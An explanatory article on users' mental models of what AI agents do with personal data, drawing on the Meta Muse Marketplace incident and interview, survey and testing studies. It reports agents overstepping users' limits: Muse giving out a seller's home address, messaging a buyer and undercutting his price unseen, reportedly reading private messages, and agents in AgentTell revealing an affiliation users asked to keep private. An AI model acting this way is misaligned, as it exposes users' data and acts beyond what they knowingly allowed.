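# What users believe AI agents do with their data, and the privacy risks they perceive

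## What does an AI agent do with a user's data, and how do researchers study what users believe about it?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks for a user by operating software, websites, files or accounts. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes agentic AI as generative AI with additional tools and new ways of interacting with the world. People use agents to sort email, plan trips, shop and sell. These tasks require access to personal data, often far more than the user would type into a chat window, and the agent handles most of that data out of the user's sight. Users therefore form their own beliefs about what the agent reads, where the data goes and what the agent's provider keeps, and they rely on those beliefs when deciding which accounts to connect and which permissions to grant.

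Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, acted on a mistaken belief of this sort in late September 2026, when he listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and, as an experiment, let Meta's new agent, Muse, handle the sale. Within a day, a buyer he did not know turned up outside his house late at night. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse had struck a deal, given the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived, sent the message "Yep, I'm here!" from his account. The Associated Press reported the incident in October, most fully in the updated story that KSL ran as *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. The buyer had driven half an hour and left without the keyboard, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*.

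In the first days after the incident, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on an authorization it already had. Robb later learned from Meta that he had given the authorization himself. He had granted "always allow" permissions when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which held his pickup address as part of a template for replies to buyers. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him before it gave out the address or accepted an offer.

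That assumption was reasonable, because Meta promised in its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. SiliconANGLE reported that Muse's requests to the outside world go through a separate component, the Sentinel, which notifies the user only if it finds no existing policy authorizing the action. By that account, a user who has already chosen "always allow" gets no notification. Robb also complained that, for another item he was selling, Muse apparently suggested he would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged a pricing error. A better understanding of permissions might have kept Robb's address private, but it would not have prevented the pricing error.

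This single anecdote doesn't show how many users share Robb's assumption. He was also hardly a typical user, since he tests gadgets for a living and told Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, that he went into the trial "like a guinea pig." If anything, his experience should have made the misunderstanding less likely.

### The path of the data through an errand

Suppose a user asks an agent to sell a bicycle through an online marketplace. The table shows an example of the path data might take during this task. Products differ, and the table does not describe Muse's internals. The "provider" is the company that runs the agent or the model behind it. A "permission prompt" is a request for the user to approve an action or a use of data before the agent proceeds.

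| Step | What happens to the data | What the user can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The user names the item, a minimum price and some pickup times. | All of it |
| Reading | The agent opens the marketplace and takes in interface data, meaning screenshots of the page or the page's underlying code. Unrelated messages and a saved address come along if they are on the page. | The page itself, in products that display the agent's browser, but not what the agent extracts from it |
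| Transmission | The screenshot or text goes to the provider's servers, where the language model produces the next action. | Nothing |
| Outside services | The agent queries a calendar for free times or a map for a meeting place. | At most a short status line |
| Messages to other people | Buyers receive replies from the user's account, with a price and perhaps an address. | The text, once the user opens the thread; beforehand, only if a permission prompt appears |
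| Logs | The provider's systems record the time, the device and the actions. | Nothing, or a history page if the provider offers one |
| Agent memory | The system saves facts for later sessions, such as the part of town where the user lives. | Sometimes a list in the settings |

Agents run on the same language models as chatbots, but they work in a loop. As KSL explained, the agent reads the screen, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Each round can send a new screenshot to the provider's servers, so a sale that takes thirty rounds of clicking and bargaining may send data there thirty times after a single request from the user. The loop also runs while the user is elsewhere. Meta advertises that Muse keeps working after people close the app.

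Providers can make more of this visible. Meta offers what it calls a complete audit trail of everything Muse has done and plans to do. That helps a user who opens it in time, but Robb found out about his sale after the buyer had already been to the house.

### Collection, transmission, sharing and storage

A data practice is anything an agent or its provider does with a user's data. Four practices matter most for what users believe, and agents differ from chatbots in each.

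Collection covers both data the user types and data the agent reads from a screen, page, file or account. Users of a plain chatbot control most collection by choosing what to type or upload, so someone who leaves out a medical condition has mostly withheld it. The provider also gathers some technical data automatically. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists the user's internet address, browser type, time zone and the date and time of each request. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), an issue brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, attributes the difference between agents and earlier chatbots to the agents' tools, which include programming interfaces, data stores and extensions that can fetch current information about a person. Some agents take screenshots of the browser window to fill a shopping cart, and Berrick notes that a screenshot can support inferences about intimate parts of the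 user's life. Inference here means working out personal facts that the user never stated.

A user's request also doesn't set the limits of what an agent collects. Berrick gives the example of a business that asks an agent to project six months of sales revenue. Without being told which files to open, the agent may decide that it needs the last two years of figures, retrieve them with a search tool and, if they are missing or contain errors, look through other documents. A household agent might similarly search old messages to find out when its user is usually at home. The Freedom of the Press Foundation relays a report that Muse read a technology columnist's private messages without explicit permission. Granting access once can also expose years of history. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card account has all the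 past transactions within a second.

Transmission is the movement of data from the user's device or account to the servers that run the agent. A chatbot transmits data when the user presses "send," but an agent transmits whatever it has just read at every turn of the loop, without any action by the user. Some agents don't run on the user's device. Muse, for example, runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in Meta's cloud, where Meta also stores the data and credentials for connected services.

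Meta's policies forbid it to look inside that machine, SiliconANGLE reported, but a Meta vice president, David Singleton, told *Wired* that the company technically could. Meta plans a later version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds. Until then, users can correctly believe both that Meta is able to see what is on the machine and that its rules forbid it to look. Anyone who scores users' beliefs as correct or incorrect has to decide whether the question was about what Meta is able to do or what its policies allow.

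Sharing means passing data to another company or person, who can use it for their own purposes. In transmission, by contrast, the recipient is still working for the user. In an ordinary chatbot conversation, only the provider needs to receive the user's data, but an agent often has to share data to complete its task. For example, it may need to give a buyer an address to collect a bicycle from, or give a hotel a name to reserve a room.

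An agent can also reveal a fact without writing it in any message. Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops scripts on one website from reading another site's protected data. An agent that works across both sites gets around this separation without breaking the rule, because what it read on the first site stays in its context, the material the model uses to produce its next action. In the motivating example of *AgentTell* (2026), agents read a user's affiliation on one website and then carried out a task on another. They picked the route that matched the affiliation in 90.3% of sessions, although the user had asked them to keep it private and the task did not require disclosing it. The second site could work out the affiliation from the agent's choices alone, so a user who checked every outgoing message would find nothing wrong.

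Storage means keeping data after the task ends, in logs, chat history, agent memory or training sets. Chatbots store data in the same places, which are already easy to confuse. A temporary chat in ChatGPT stays out of the user's history, creates no memories and is not used for model training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Agents add new material to each place. OpenAI's policy for Europe counts the actions a user takes and the people they interact with as usage data. According to *ChatGPT Data Privacy*, a post on DataNorth's company blog, OpenAI keeps a deleted standard chat for 30 days but keeps text, screenshots and session data from its cloud browser for 90. Users of OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, can switch off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

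A provider can also put stored data to a secondary use, meaning a purpose other than the task the user shared it for. The Freedom of the Press Foundation points out that Meta trains its models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. Meta also says it does not pass Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine to its advertising systems. A user who assumes that Meta uses this data by default for both training and advertising, or for neither, will therefore be wrong about one of them.

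### Mental models

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system operates. It guides how the person uses the system, and it may be wrong or incomplete. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says the idea came into computing from psychology. In the work it reviews, people break a complicated system into a few parts and let one part of their mental model represent many parts of the real system. This "imperfect representation" is unavoidable, since nobody could keep every mail server in mind while using email.

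Security researchers took up the idea because people protect themselves against the threats they picture. The classic example is Rick Wash's 2010 study of home computer security. From interviews with home computer users, Wash identified eight folk models, four about viruses and four about hackers. In one of the hacker models, hackers are criminals who target "big fish," meaning rich or important people. Someone who believes this and is neither rich nor important sees no reason to secure a home computer. That conclusion follows from the model, but the model overlooks criminals who hijack ordinary home computers to build large networks called botnets. Wash could thus explain that people ignored expert advice because it addressed a danger missing from their model, not because they were lazy or stupid.

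Wang and colleagues cite Camp's five mental models of computer risk, in which people liken it to physical security, medicine, crime, warfare or a market. They also cite a study of ChatGPT by Zhang and colleagues that identified three models of how the system generates a response and two of how it improves through training. Wang and colleagues' own study adds four models of how data flows among a chatbot, its plugins and the companies behind them.

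Robb's assumption about Muse works like Wash's big fish. If an agent always checks with its user before doing anything important, "always allow" is harmless and saves some tapping. Telling a user who assumes this to be careful with permissions does little good, because they think they already have been.

### How researchers find out what users believe

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, and each way of getting at one has its own blind spot.

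Researchers usually start with interviews. They ask participants what they do with a system, what they tell it and what they hold back, then follow up on the answers. Interviews reveal beliefs that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. Many studies also ask participants to draw where their data goes, which requires more detail than saying that it "goes to the cloud". In drawing a hotel booking, for example, a participant must decide whether to give the hotel website its own box and which way the data flows.

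Wang and colleagues combined the two with 21 adults who had all used chatbots before. They recruited through university mailing lists, public libraries, Craigslist and the online panel Prolific, and paid each participant $25. Participants tried to book a New York hotel with both Google's Gemini, using Google's own hotel plugin, and ChatGPT, using an extension from the travel company Expedia. About half started with each system. After three pilot sessions in which the chatbots gave inconsistent responses, the researchers supplied the prompts. They also provided a shared account and a sheet of invented personal details. They stopped participants just before the booking went through and showed them a screenshot of a successful confirmation instead. Each participant then drew the flow of data for both systems while thinking aloud.

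These precautions protected the participants and made the sessions comparable, but they also meant that participants had nothing at stake, because the name and account belonged to no real person. The study can show which ideas of the data flow exist among people like these 21, but not how common each one is among users, and it provides little evidence of how people act with their own data. Drawings are also hard to interpret, because people who have never thought about a data flow will usually still draw one when asked. Researchers can't easily tell whether a drawing reflects a belief that has guided someone's behavior for months or one they made up during the session.

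The set-up also limits how far findings about chatbots apply to agents. Wang and colleagues' participants used systems that call on outside companies, as agents do, but they entered the personal details themselves from the sheet, and no software read their screens or went through their accounts. Their beliefs about Expedia's role are reasonable evidence of how people think about agents that deal with outside companies, but much weaker evidence of what people think an agent collects.

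Surveys with scenarios reach more people. The researcher describes a short task done by an agent, varies one detail at a time (such as whether the agent reads a calendar or medical records), and asks how acceptable or how likely each version is. With several hundred respondents, this gives an estimate of how common a view is and shows which details change people's opinions. But respondents are judging an agent they have imagined from a short description, and they can learn from that description the very thing the survey was meant to test, such as whether they knew that agents take screenshots.

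To find out whether a belief or a notice changes what people do, researchers need an experiment. They randomly assign participants to different versions of a system, such as one whose permission prompt names the home address and one whose prompt mentions only "profile information," and count how many people in each group approve. Random assignment rules out the explanation that cautious people ended up in one group. However, experiments are short, and they often use invented data for the same ethical reasons that Wang and colleagues did. People may well share a fictional address more freely than their own.

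Audits of donated data come closest to capturing everyday use. Participants download their own histories from a provider and give them to researchers, who check, for example, how often a health condition appears or which saved memories contain facts about other people. Researchers therefore don't have to rely on what people remember disclosing. But donors volunteer, and those who worry most about privacy are presumably the least willing to share their chat history. The export also covers only what the provider includes and doesn't show what donors believe, so researchers must also question them to compare the record with what they expected to find.

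Other studies, such as *AgentTell*, test agents without involving users. These tests provide evidence of what agents do, which researchers need before they can call a user's belief about an agent mistaken.

### Two theories of disclosure

Researchers often explain why people disclose data using the privacy calculus, the theory that people weigh the expected benefits of disclosure against its perceived risks. It goes back to work by Laufer and Wolfe in the 1970s. In its simplest form, a person discloses when *B* > *p* × *h*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the perceived probability of harm and *h* how bad the harm would be. All three are the person's own estimates, so they depend on that person's mental model of the agent. Someone who thinks that an agent asks before every important step, for example, will put *p* low. For Robb the benefit was to escape the haggling, and he judged the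 risk as if he would review every message before it was sent. The theory fits agents less well than web forms, where a person decides about one disclosure at a time. A user who connects an account to an agent decides once, in advance, about a long series of disclosures whose content and recipients are still unknown.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from, which is a separate question from whether someone agreed to it. The theory describes a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes (in confidence, for example, or in exchange for something). A doctor may properly share a patient's diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the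 patient's employer. Most of the flow in Robb's case was normal, since sellers on Facebook Marketplace routinely give a pickup address to a buyer who has agreed on a price. But it violated the transmission principle, because the norm in a private sale is that the seller gives out the address knowingly, when ready for the buyer to come. Robb's "always allow" permitted the disclosure, but the flow still broke that norm.

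## What do users think an agent collects?

To weigh up a disclosure, or to object to one, a user needs a rough idea of what the agent takes in, and even experienced users can lack one. The most direct evidence comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PrivWeb*, who interviewed 15 people in China before designing PrivWeb, an add-on that hides private details from agents working in a browser. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied ChatGPT.)

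### Interviews with 15 experienced users

Zhang and colleagues recruited interviewees on the Chinese social networks WeChat and RedNote, using a screening survey that asked which GUI agents people had used and for how long. GUI agents operate a graphical interface by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Fourteen of the 15 interviewees were men, 12 were between 26 and 35, and 11 listed a master's degree or a PhD. Six had used AutoGLM, a Chinese agent that can operate a phone, five had used Manus, and four OpenAI's Operator. The group included a teacher, three freelancers and two civil servants, but was far more technical than the public. Two people, one of them a civil servant, used agents they had developed themselves.

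The interviewers first told participants that they were particularly interested in privacy and control. They then asked questions such as "what is the process a GUI agent follows when it handles data?" They also asked how participants thought they were informed about agents' data practices, and what privacy concerns came to mind. The published script has no direct question about what an agent collects. The open questions avoid suggesting answers, but a participant who didn't mention screenshots may still have known about them. The opening remarks may also have prompted worries that participants rarely had while using an agent.

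Many interviewees had no clear idea what agents collected or shared. One had not looked at the privacy policies, and another said they would never read them because they lacked the time and the expertise to judge them. Interviewees commonly thought that agents took screenshots and could use whatever the screenshots contained. Many worried that an agent could easily pick up account names and passwords during a login or from a website's main page. A front-end developer thought the agent obtained all of a user's personal information and said, "It feels like it can crawl all information" in the browser. Some believed that agents could collect internal company files from their laptops or expose the financial information they used for payments.

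A few comments described risks beyond the agent's own data collection. One freelancer worried that tracking where people live and what they buy would allow someone to estimate their economic status. Someone could make that inference no matter who collected the data. A PhD student pointed out that searching on the travel site Ctrip gives Ctrip an opportunity to gather personal information. That is true whether a person or an agent does the searching. A user who sees the risk this way might watch the website closely and pay little attention to the agent.

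Zhang and colleagues rarely say how many people held each belief, instead using words like "some" and "many". They also twice cite a participant "P16", although they list only 15 participants. The interviews are therefore best read as a list of beliefs that some experienced users hold. Of the kinds of data they mentioned, screenshots were apparently the most familiar.

### What an agent reads from a page

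The belief about screenshots is correct for many agents, but agents can also read a page in other ways. A browser turns a page's code into a structured tree of elements, called the document object model (DOM), and draws some of those elements on the screen. It also builds an accessibility tree, a simpler description of the page for screen readers and other tools that help disabled people. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by whether they rely mainly on screenshots, the DOM or the accessibility tree.

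| What the agent reads | What it contains | What it can miss | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | Whatever is visible, including notifications if the image covers the whole screen | Text further down the page or inside a closed menu | Operator; the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini |
| Page code (the DOM) | The page's text and structure, including parts that are off-screen or hidden | Text that is part of an image | Browser Use |
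| Accessibility tree | Buttons, links, headings and form fields, with their labels | Some of the layout and styling | WebSurfer, part of Microsoft's AutoGen |

An agent that relies on screenshots has to find a button in the image and click there. If the button is below the visible part of the page, the agent must scroll down and take another screenshot. When the agent uses a text version of the page, the software around the model numbers every element, and the model replies with an instruction such as "click [1582]". *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) takes this example from a test environment for web agents. With the text version, the model may have the button's text before anyone has scrolled to it.

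The full code of a web page is often too long to be practical, so many developers use the accessibility tree instead. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) recommends combining the tree with screenshots, because an agent that relies on the tree alone may click on something behind an open dialog box. A user who pictures such an agent only looking at the screen doesn't realize that it also reads the accessibility tree.

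Page code can hold data that the user can't see, because websites often load more than they display. Suppose someone asks an agent to check when a parcel will arrive. The order page shows the delivery date and a closed menu labeled "Saved addresses". The user sees only the label, as would anyone looking at a screenshot. But if the site loaded the addresses along with the page, an agent that reads the code can take in the user's office address and their parents' address without opening the menu, and a user watching its every click would have no sign that it had. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) lists the contents of dropdown menus among the things that page code includes and screenshots lack.

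Screenshots create a different gap between what users think an agent collects and what it does collect, because people don't notice everything on their screens. On a phone, the image can include the status bar, app icons and a message that happens to arrive during the task. *PriMobiBench* (Cen, Cong et al., 2026) lists ten phone agents and models, all of which use screenshots. Four also use the accessibility tree, including the mobile version of AutoGLM, while UI-TARS-2 uses only screenshots. The Chinese interviewees had used products from both families. To test how much a model can read from such images, Cen and colleagues planted invented personal details in screenshots from 16 apps. The highest extraction rate was 82.5%, which suggests that a model can often read details that may be incidental to the user.

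On a computer, the accessibility tree can include more than the page the agent is working on. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that receives a verification code from a system notification when the user only wants help replying to an email. The paper notes that even a request to summarize one email can expose notifications, background windows and unrelated browser tabs, and that many agents send the entire tree to a remote server when the task needs only a small part of it. Yu and colleagues added the codes and notifications to their test data themselves, so their work shows how this happens but doesn't measure how often it happens to real users.

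Tests of real products show large differences in the data they collect. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular AI assistants that people add to Chrome. They visited 20 websites with each one, half of them private, such as a health portal or an email account. On every site they asked the assistant to summarize the page and answer a question about it, and recorded the data that left the browser. Harpa sent the full page code from all 20 sites. Merlin was the only one that also took what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a US tax website. TinaMind captured only the part of the page in view. Perplexity's assistant sent the page's address and its own server fetched the page, so it couldn't read anything behind the user's login.

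These assistants mostly answer questions about a page, while many agents do much more, and the tests are more than a year old. Still, all ten assistants had a similar browser side panel and the same summary feature, so a user could hardly have guessed from these which one would copy a tax form.

### Were the users mistaken?

Zhang and colleagues write that some participants "mistakenly believed" that agents could collect company files or expose payment information. They don't report which agents these participants had in mind or how they established that the beliefs were wrong. Whether an agent can collect company files depends on the product and on the access the user has given it.

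The belief was wrong about Operator in ordinary use. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers and could not open a file on the user's laptop unless the user uploaded it. The belief is right about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared after these interviews. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) describes how OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, where it can run commands and read and write files. What it can access depends on its settings, the tools the user has switched on and whether the user has isolated it from the rest of the machine, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). If an employee installs it on a work laptop with broad access, it can probably read company files, but the employee could also confine it to a single folder.

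Some interviewees already had reason to hold this belief in 2025. One of them used agents to rename files, which requires some access to files. The teacher had used Open Interpreter, which runs code on the user's own computer. Even an agent with no access to the file system can capture a confidential document if it takes a screenshot while the document is open on the desktop. Zhang and colleagues report only a belief that agents could collect company files, not the mistaken belief that every agent copies them.

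The PrivWeb team's own data also count against the verdict on payment information. To test PrivWeb, team members ran web agents on their own laptops, with real accounts, in 107 sessions of tasks such as shopping, travel and work. They marked 2,189 distinct pieces of sensitive information that the agents had encountered, about 20 per session, of which 16 were financial. The team made up the tasks, so the numbers don't describe typical use, but they show that agents come across financial information during ordinary errands. The participants may have meant something stronger by "expose", such as leaking card details to strangers, in which case the test doesn't show whether they were right.

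Websites normally show dots in place of a password, so a screenshot taken during login doesn't reveal it. But software that copies the contents of form fields, as Merlin did, could copy the password itself. A user who types a password into the agent's instructions gives it to the agent directly.

The developer who thought an agent could "crawl" everything in the browser had used Claude's computer-use agent, which works from screenshots. Each screenshot shows what is on the screen, without the contents of closed tabs or the list of saved passwords. Over a longer task, the agent can open more pages, including ones where the user is logged in. The developer therefore overestimated what the agent receives at each step, but was closer to right about what it could access.

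Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, users must let it read the text of web pages and take screenshots before they can install it. They can then approve sites one at a time or give a site "always allow" status, and an employer can restrict the extension to a list of approved sites. Two people with the same extension can therefore hold opposite beliefs about what it reads and both be right. Anthropic advises users to keep it away from banking, health records and anything involving credentials, which implies that the extension could otherwise read them.

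### What software practitioners understand

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, conducted between June and August 2026, and a later survey of 115 respondents. People who build software might be expected to understand better than other users what an agent collects. The practitioners used coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run commands on a developer's machine. Fourteen interviewees used AI assistants every day, and half were senior staff. Nine worked in Sweden, and the rest in Brazil, China, the Netherlands and Australia. The researchers distributed the survey through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media, and about 61% of respondents had used AI assistants for more than a year.

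The interviewees understood what they could watch or check, such as changed files, logs and the reasoning the agent displayed. They were much less sure how the agent decided what to do, when it would ask for permission and how it used their data. One said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me." Another knew the basic principles of machine learning but felt unsure what the coding software did in the background. A third had trouble following the activity of sub-agents, the helpers a main agent starts for parts of a task, and said "you can't really perceive that."

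In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed the agent's changes by hand, and 67.0% checked its reasoning or logs. Reviewing changes works well for finding out what an agent did, but poorly for finding out what it read. Suppose an agent fixing a faulty login page opens a settings file that contains a database password, then edits a different file. The list of changes shows only the edit, so the developer would have to watch the agent work or search the logs to discover that it read the password. Only 26.2% of the 107 people who answered the questions on oversight said they watched which files the agent read, while 45.8% wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. One interviewee wanted a picture of the computer's folders that traced "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw."

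Nevertheless, 73.0% of survey respondents claimed full understanding of the agent's behavior, 24.3% claimed partial understanding and 0.9% claimed none. Almost half of the interviewees, however, described their understanding as partial or absent. Salerno and colleagues caution against comparing the two groups directly, and note that people tend to overrate their understanding of a topic. The format probably also contributed to the difference, because a person has to explain how the agent works in an interview and may discover gaps while doing so, whereas a survey respondent only has to pick an option. The survey question was also about the agent's behavior in general, so someone could sincerely claim full understanding while thinking of the code the agent writes, without knowing which files it reads.

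Of the 115 respondents, 72 (62.6%) had also doubted that an agent was doing what it said it was doing. Since 84 claimed full understanding, at least 41 must have done so despite having had such doubts. The two can be compatible. One respondent wrote that they understood the technical setup and still sometimes doubted the agent's account of its actions, and an expert may have good reasons for such doubts. But the overlap makes claims of full understanding in this survey weak evidence that people know what an agent has collected.

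For some practitioners, the missing knowledge matters little in daily work. The interviewee who understood only the output decided beforehand whether a project was safe to share, kept sensitive material away from the agent, and then stopped worrying about what happened "under the hood". This precaution works as long as the agent stays within the project. It offers less protection when the agent can read the rest of the computer, and the interviewees found that access hard to see.

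### What is known about other users

Neither sample can show how common any belief is among the public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their participants, who were all Chinese and often highly skilled with technology, may have different mental models from other users. Salerno and colleagues recruited volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about permissions than most people. Their practitioners could also consult file changes, command histories and logs, and would have known how to read them.

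Lay users probably don't understand collection any better, since people with more experience and information find it unclear, but their beliefs may differ. A developer who knows that pages consist of code can worry about an agent crawling through it. Someone who has only used chatbots might think an agent knows only what they type, and so underestimate its reach, which some of the Chinese interviewees may have overestimated. This is a guess, and we would have to ask such people to test it.

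Studies with less specialized participants have mostly asked about privacy concerns rather than what people think agents collect. *See-Control* (2025), which presents a robotic arm that operates a phone, includes a questionnaire for 25 people of widely varying ages and educational backgrounds. Eighteen had privacy or security concerns about existing phone agents, but the reported results don't show what they thought those agents collected. The questionnaire in *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition–Affect–Conation Framework* (2026) has the same limitation. It asks whether people are concerned about the amount of personal information OpenClaw collects, so someone who thinks it reads every file and someone who thinks it reads only their messages could both answer "strongly agree".

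*Assistant or Actor?* asked students about their expectations and concerns before letting them use OpenClaw. The researchers had set up the computer with a test email account and folders of made-up tuition statements and internship offers. As in Wang and colleagues' hotel-booking sessions, no personal data was at risk, and the researchers had already decided which folders the agent could open.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) comes closest to studying a general sample. Participants read short descriptions of tasks and decided which data they would let an agent use. In a quarter of the 20 permission questions, the agent asked for data that the task didn't need. This is a good way to study what people will permit. But every permission question warned that the agent or its tools might collect incorrect or unnecessary data, so we can't tell whether participants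 would have expected this without the warning.

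## Where do users think the data goes, and who do they think receives it?

A user can know what an agent reads and still be wrong about who receives it. When an agent books a hotel room, the guest's name has to reach the hotel, usually through a booking site, but it also reaches the company that runs the language model, and nothing on the screen shows that step. The most detailed evidence on who users think receives their data comes from Wang and colleagues, whose 21 participants tried to book a New York hotel through Gemini and through ChatGPT and then drew where they thought the data went.

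### Four pictures of a hotel booking

The participants lived in the United States and were aged 18 to 62. They included a writer, a construction worker, a healthcare worker and several people in IT, and 16 used chatbots at least once a week. Wang and colleagues sorted their drawings into four mental models, named after the chatbot's role. In the table, the "company" is Google for Gemini and OpenAI for ChatGPT, and the "plugin" is the booking service connected to the chatbot (Google Hotels for Gemini and Expedia for ChatGPT). The name "agent" refers to a go-between, as in "travel agent", not to an AI agent.

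| Mental model | Who appears in the data flow | Trust in the chatbot | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Key player | User, chatbot, company | Separate from trust in the company | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, company, plugin | Follows trust in the company | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | User, company and chatbot as one, sometimes a plugin | The same as trust in the company | 4 | 0 |
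| Agent | User, chatbot, plugin | The company is not in the picture | 9 | 21 |

People with the key player model thought Gemini did most of the work and consulted Google along the way. A 25-year-old IT worker drew his data going from Gemini to Google and to a box with a question mark, which he called a "black box". He thought Google had strict rules for personal data but didn't assume Gemini followed them. An 18-year-old student drew Gemini's server larger than Google's.

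In the medium model, users see Gemini as only a way to reach Google. A 62-year-old university employee drew it as a conduit and thought Google chose the hotels and gave them her details. She considered her credit card number the most dangerous thing to share, but felt safe because Google was a big company.

People with the representation model made no distinction between the agent and the company behind it. One writer said, "if you're sharing with Gemini, you're sharing with Google." This belief led people to opposite decisions. A student refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's past privacy problems, while a healthcare worker said she probably wouldn't mind because she already knew Google.

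In the agent model, the chatbot passes the request straight to the booking service and brings back the answer. An IT manager's drawing of this model for Gemini even included the payment processor that would check his card, but it didn't show Google separately. Google still appears indirectly in such a drawing because it owns Google Hotels. A developer's equivalent drawing of ChatGPT left out OpenAI entirely, and he said that his data went to "Expedia and only Expedia."

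The four models are the researchers' simplifications, and the lines between them are not sharp. For example, the key player model as defined has no booking service, yet the IT worker and the student both thought their data ended up with hotels or hotel sites. The agreement about ChatGPT is more striking than any of the counts for Gemini, since all 21 people left out the same company.

### A picture without the provider

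Someone who pictures only ChatGPT and Expedia would probably look at Expedia's privacy policy to find out what happens to their data. They would have no particular reason to look at OpenAI's, or to wonder whether anyone at OpenAI could read the conversation.

The provider always receives the prompt. *PromptPET* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise private details in a prompt before the user sends it, points out that the model needs the prompt to produce a useful response. Once the prompt is sent, the user has little control over what the provider does with it and can't check whether the provider keeps its promises. Leaving out the provider is a bigger mistake with an agent than with the chatbots in the hotel study, because an agent sends the provider more than the user types. When an agent arranges the sale of a bicycle, the buyer might receive one address, while the provider receives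 every page the agent opened.

Researchers sometimes use a similar three-part picture. *AudAgent* (2025), which presents a tool for checking agents against privacy policies, separates data flows between the user and the agent from those between the agent and third parties. This works well for an audit as long as "the agent" includes the servers of the company that runs it, but a user who thinks of the agent as the thing on the screen would not include them.

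Some participants who left OpenAI out of their drawings may have meant the ChatGPT box to include the company, so the omission doesn't prove they believed OpenAI received nothing. They had long known Google as a company with many products, so it was natural to draw Google and Gemini separately, but ChatGPT was probably a more familiar name than OpenAI. Wang and colleagues checked the drawings against the interviews, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. Asking participants directly, for example, whether OpenAI could see the dates of the hotel stay would be a better test.

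They also don't regard users' shared picture of ChatGPT as more accurate than their varied pictures of Gemini. They consider all four mental models incomplete or wrong, because several companies may hold the data at different points.

People also overlook companies when they think about other technology. *Exploring Users' Mental Models and Privacy Concerns During Interconnected Interactions*, a survey by Windl, Schlegel and Mayer published in 2024, asked 120 people on four continents about everyday combinations of devices, such as a phone that streams music to a smart speaker. Participants explained in their own words what could go wrong and who was responsible for protecting their data. The researchers rated each person's understanding from 1 to 5. The largest group, 38.4%, described sensible risks but mentioned only one party that handled the data. About 12% named at least two parties and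 fully understood the situation.

Participants who understood less were not noticeably more or less worried than the others. Concern did rise after participants thought about the scenario and learned which companies were involved, but the survey combined these two steps, so it can't separate their effects. It also covered speakers, televisions and thermostats, so it is only indirect evidence about agents. Still, it suggests that people can feel uneasy about a system without being able to say who has their data.

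### Why did people worry less about ChatGPT?

Twenty of the 21 hotel-booking participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had concerns about ChatGPT. (The paper's text once gives the Gemini figure as 14 of 15, which doesn't match its list of participants.) Wang and colleagues found this surprising because earlier privacy research suggests people are usually more comfortable when a single company runs the whole service than when outside companies take part.

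They explain the difference partly by how much each system revealed about itself. ChatGPT displayed Expedia's icon during the search, so participants could see that another company was involved, and they already knew what Expedia did. Gemini displayed an icon for Google Hotels, but most people didn't notice it or saw it as part of Google. On this account, participants had a simple, familiar picture of where their data went with ChatGPT but had to guess with Gemini, which made them worry.

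The paper lists each person's responses, so readers can check how much the mental model itself affected participants' concern. Nine people held the agent model for both systems. If that model determined their concern, they should have been about equally concerned about both.

| Model held for Gemini | People | Worried about Gemini | Worried about ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent, as for ChatGPT | 9 | 8 | 3 |
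| Key player, medium or representation | 12 | 12 | 2 |

Six of these nine worried about Gemini but not about ChatGPT, although they held the same mental model of both. Concern dropped somewhat more among the 12 whose mental model changed, so the mental model may have contributed, but it can't be the whole cause. In the Gemini sessions, nearly everyone worried, whichever mental model they held.

One likely cause is the brand. Several participants already had firm opinions about Google. One assumed that it "collects all of your data anyway", and the writer expected it to use her data "to sell us more stuff." Expedia was well known and did what people expected of a travel company. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' reputations influenced participants' mental models, and that they didn't test a less famous plugin.

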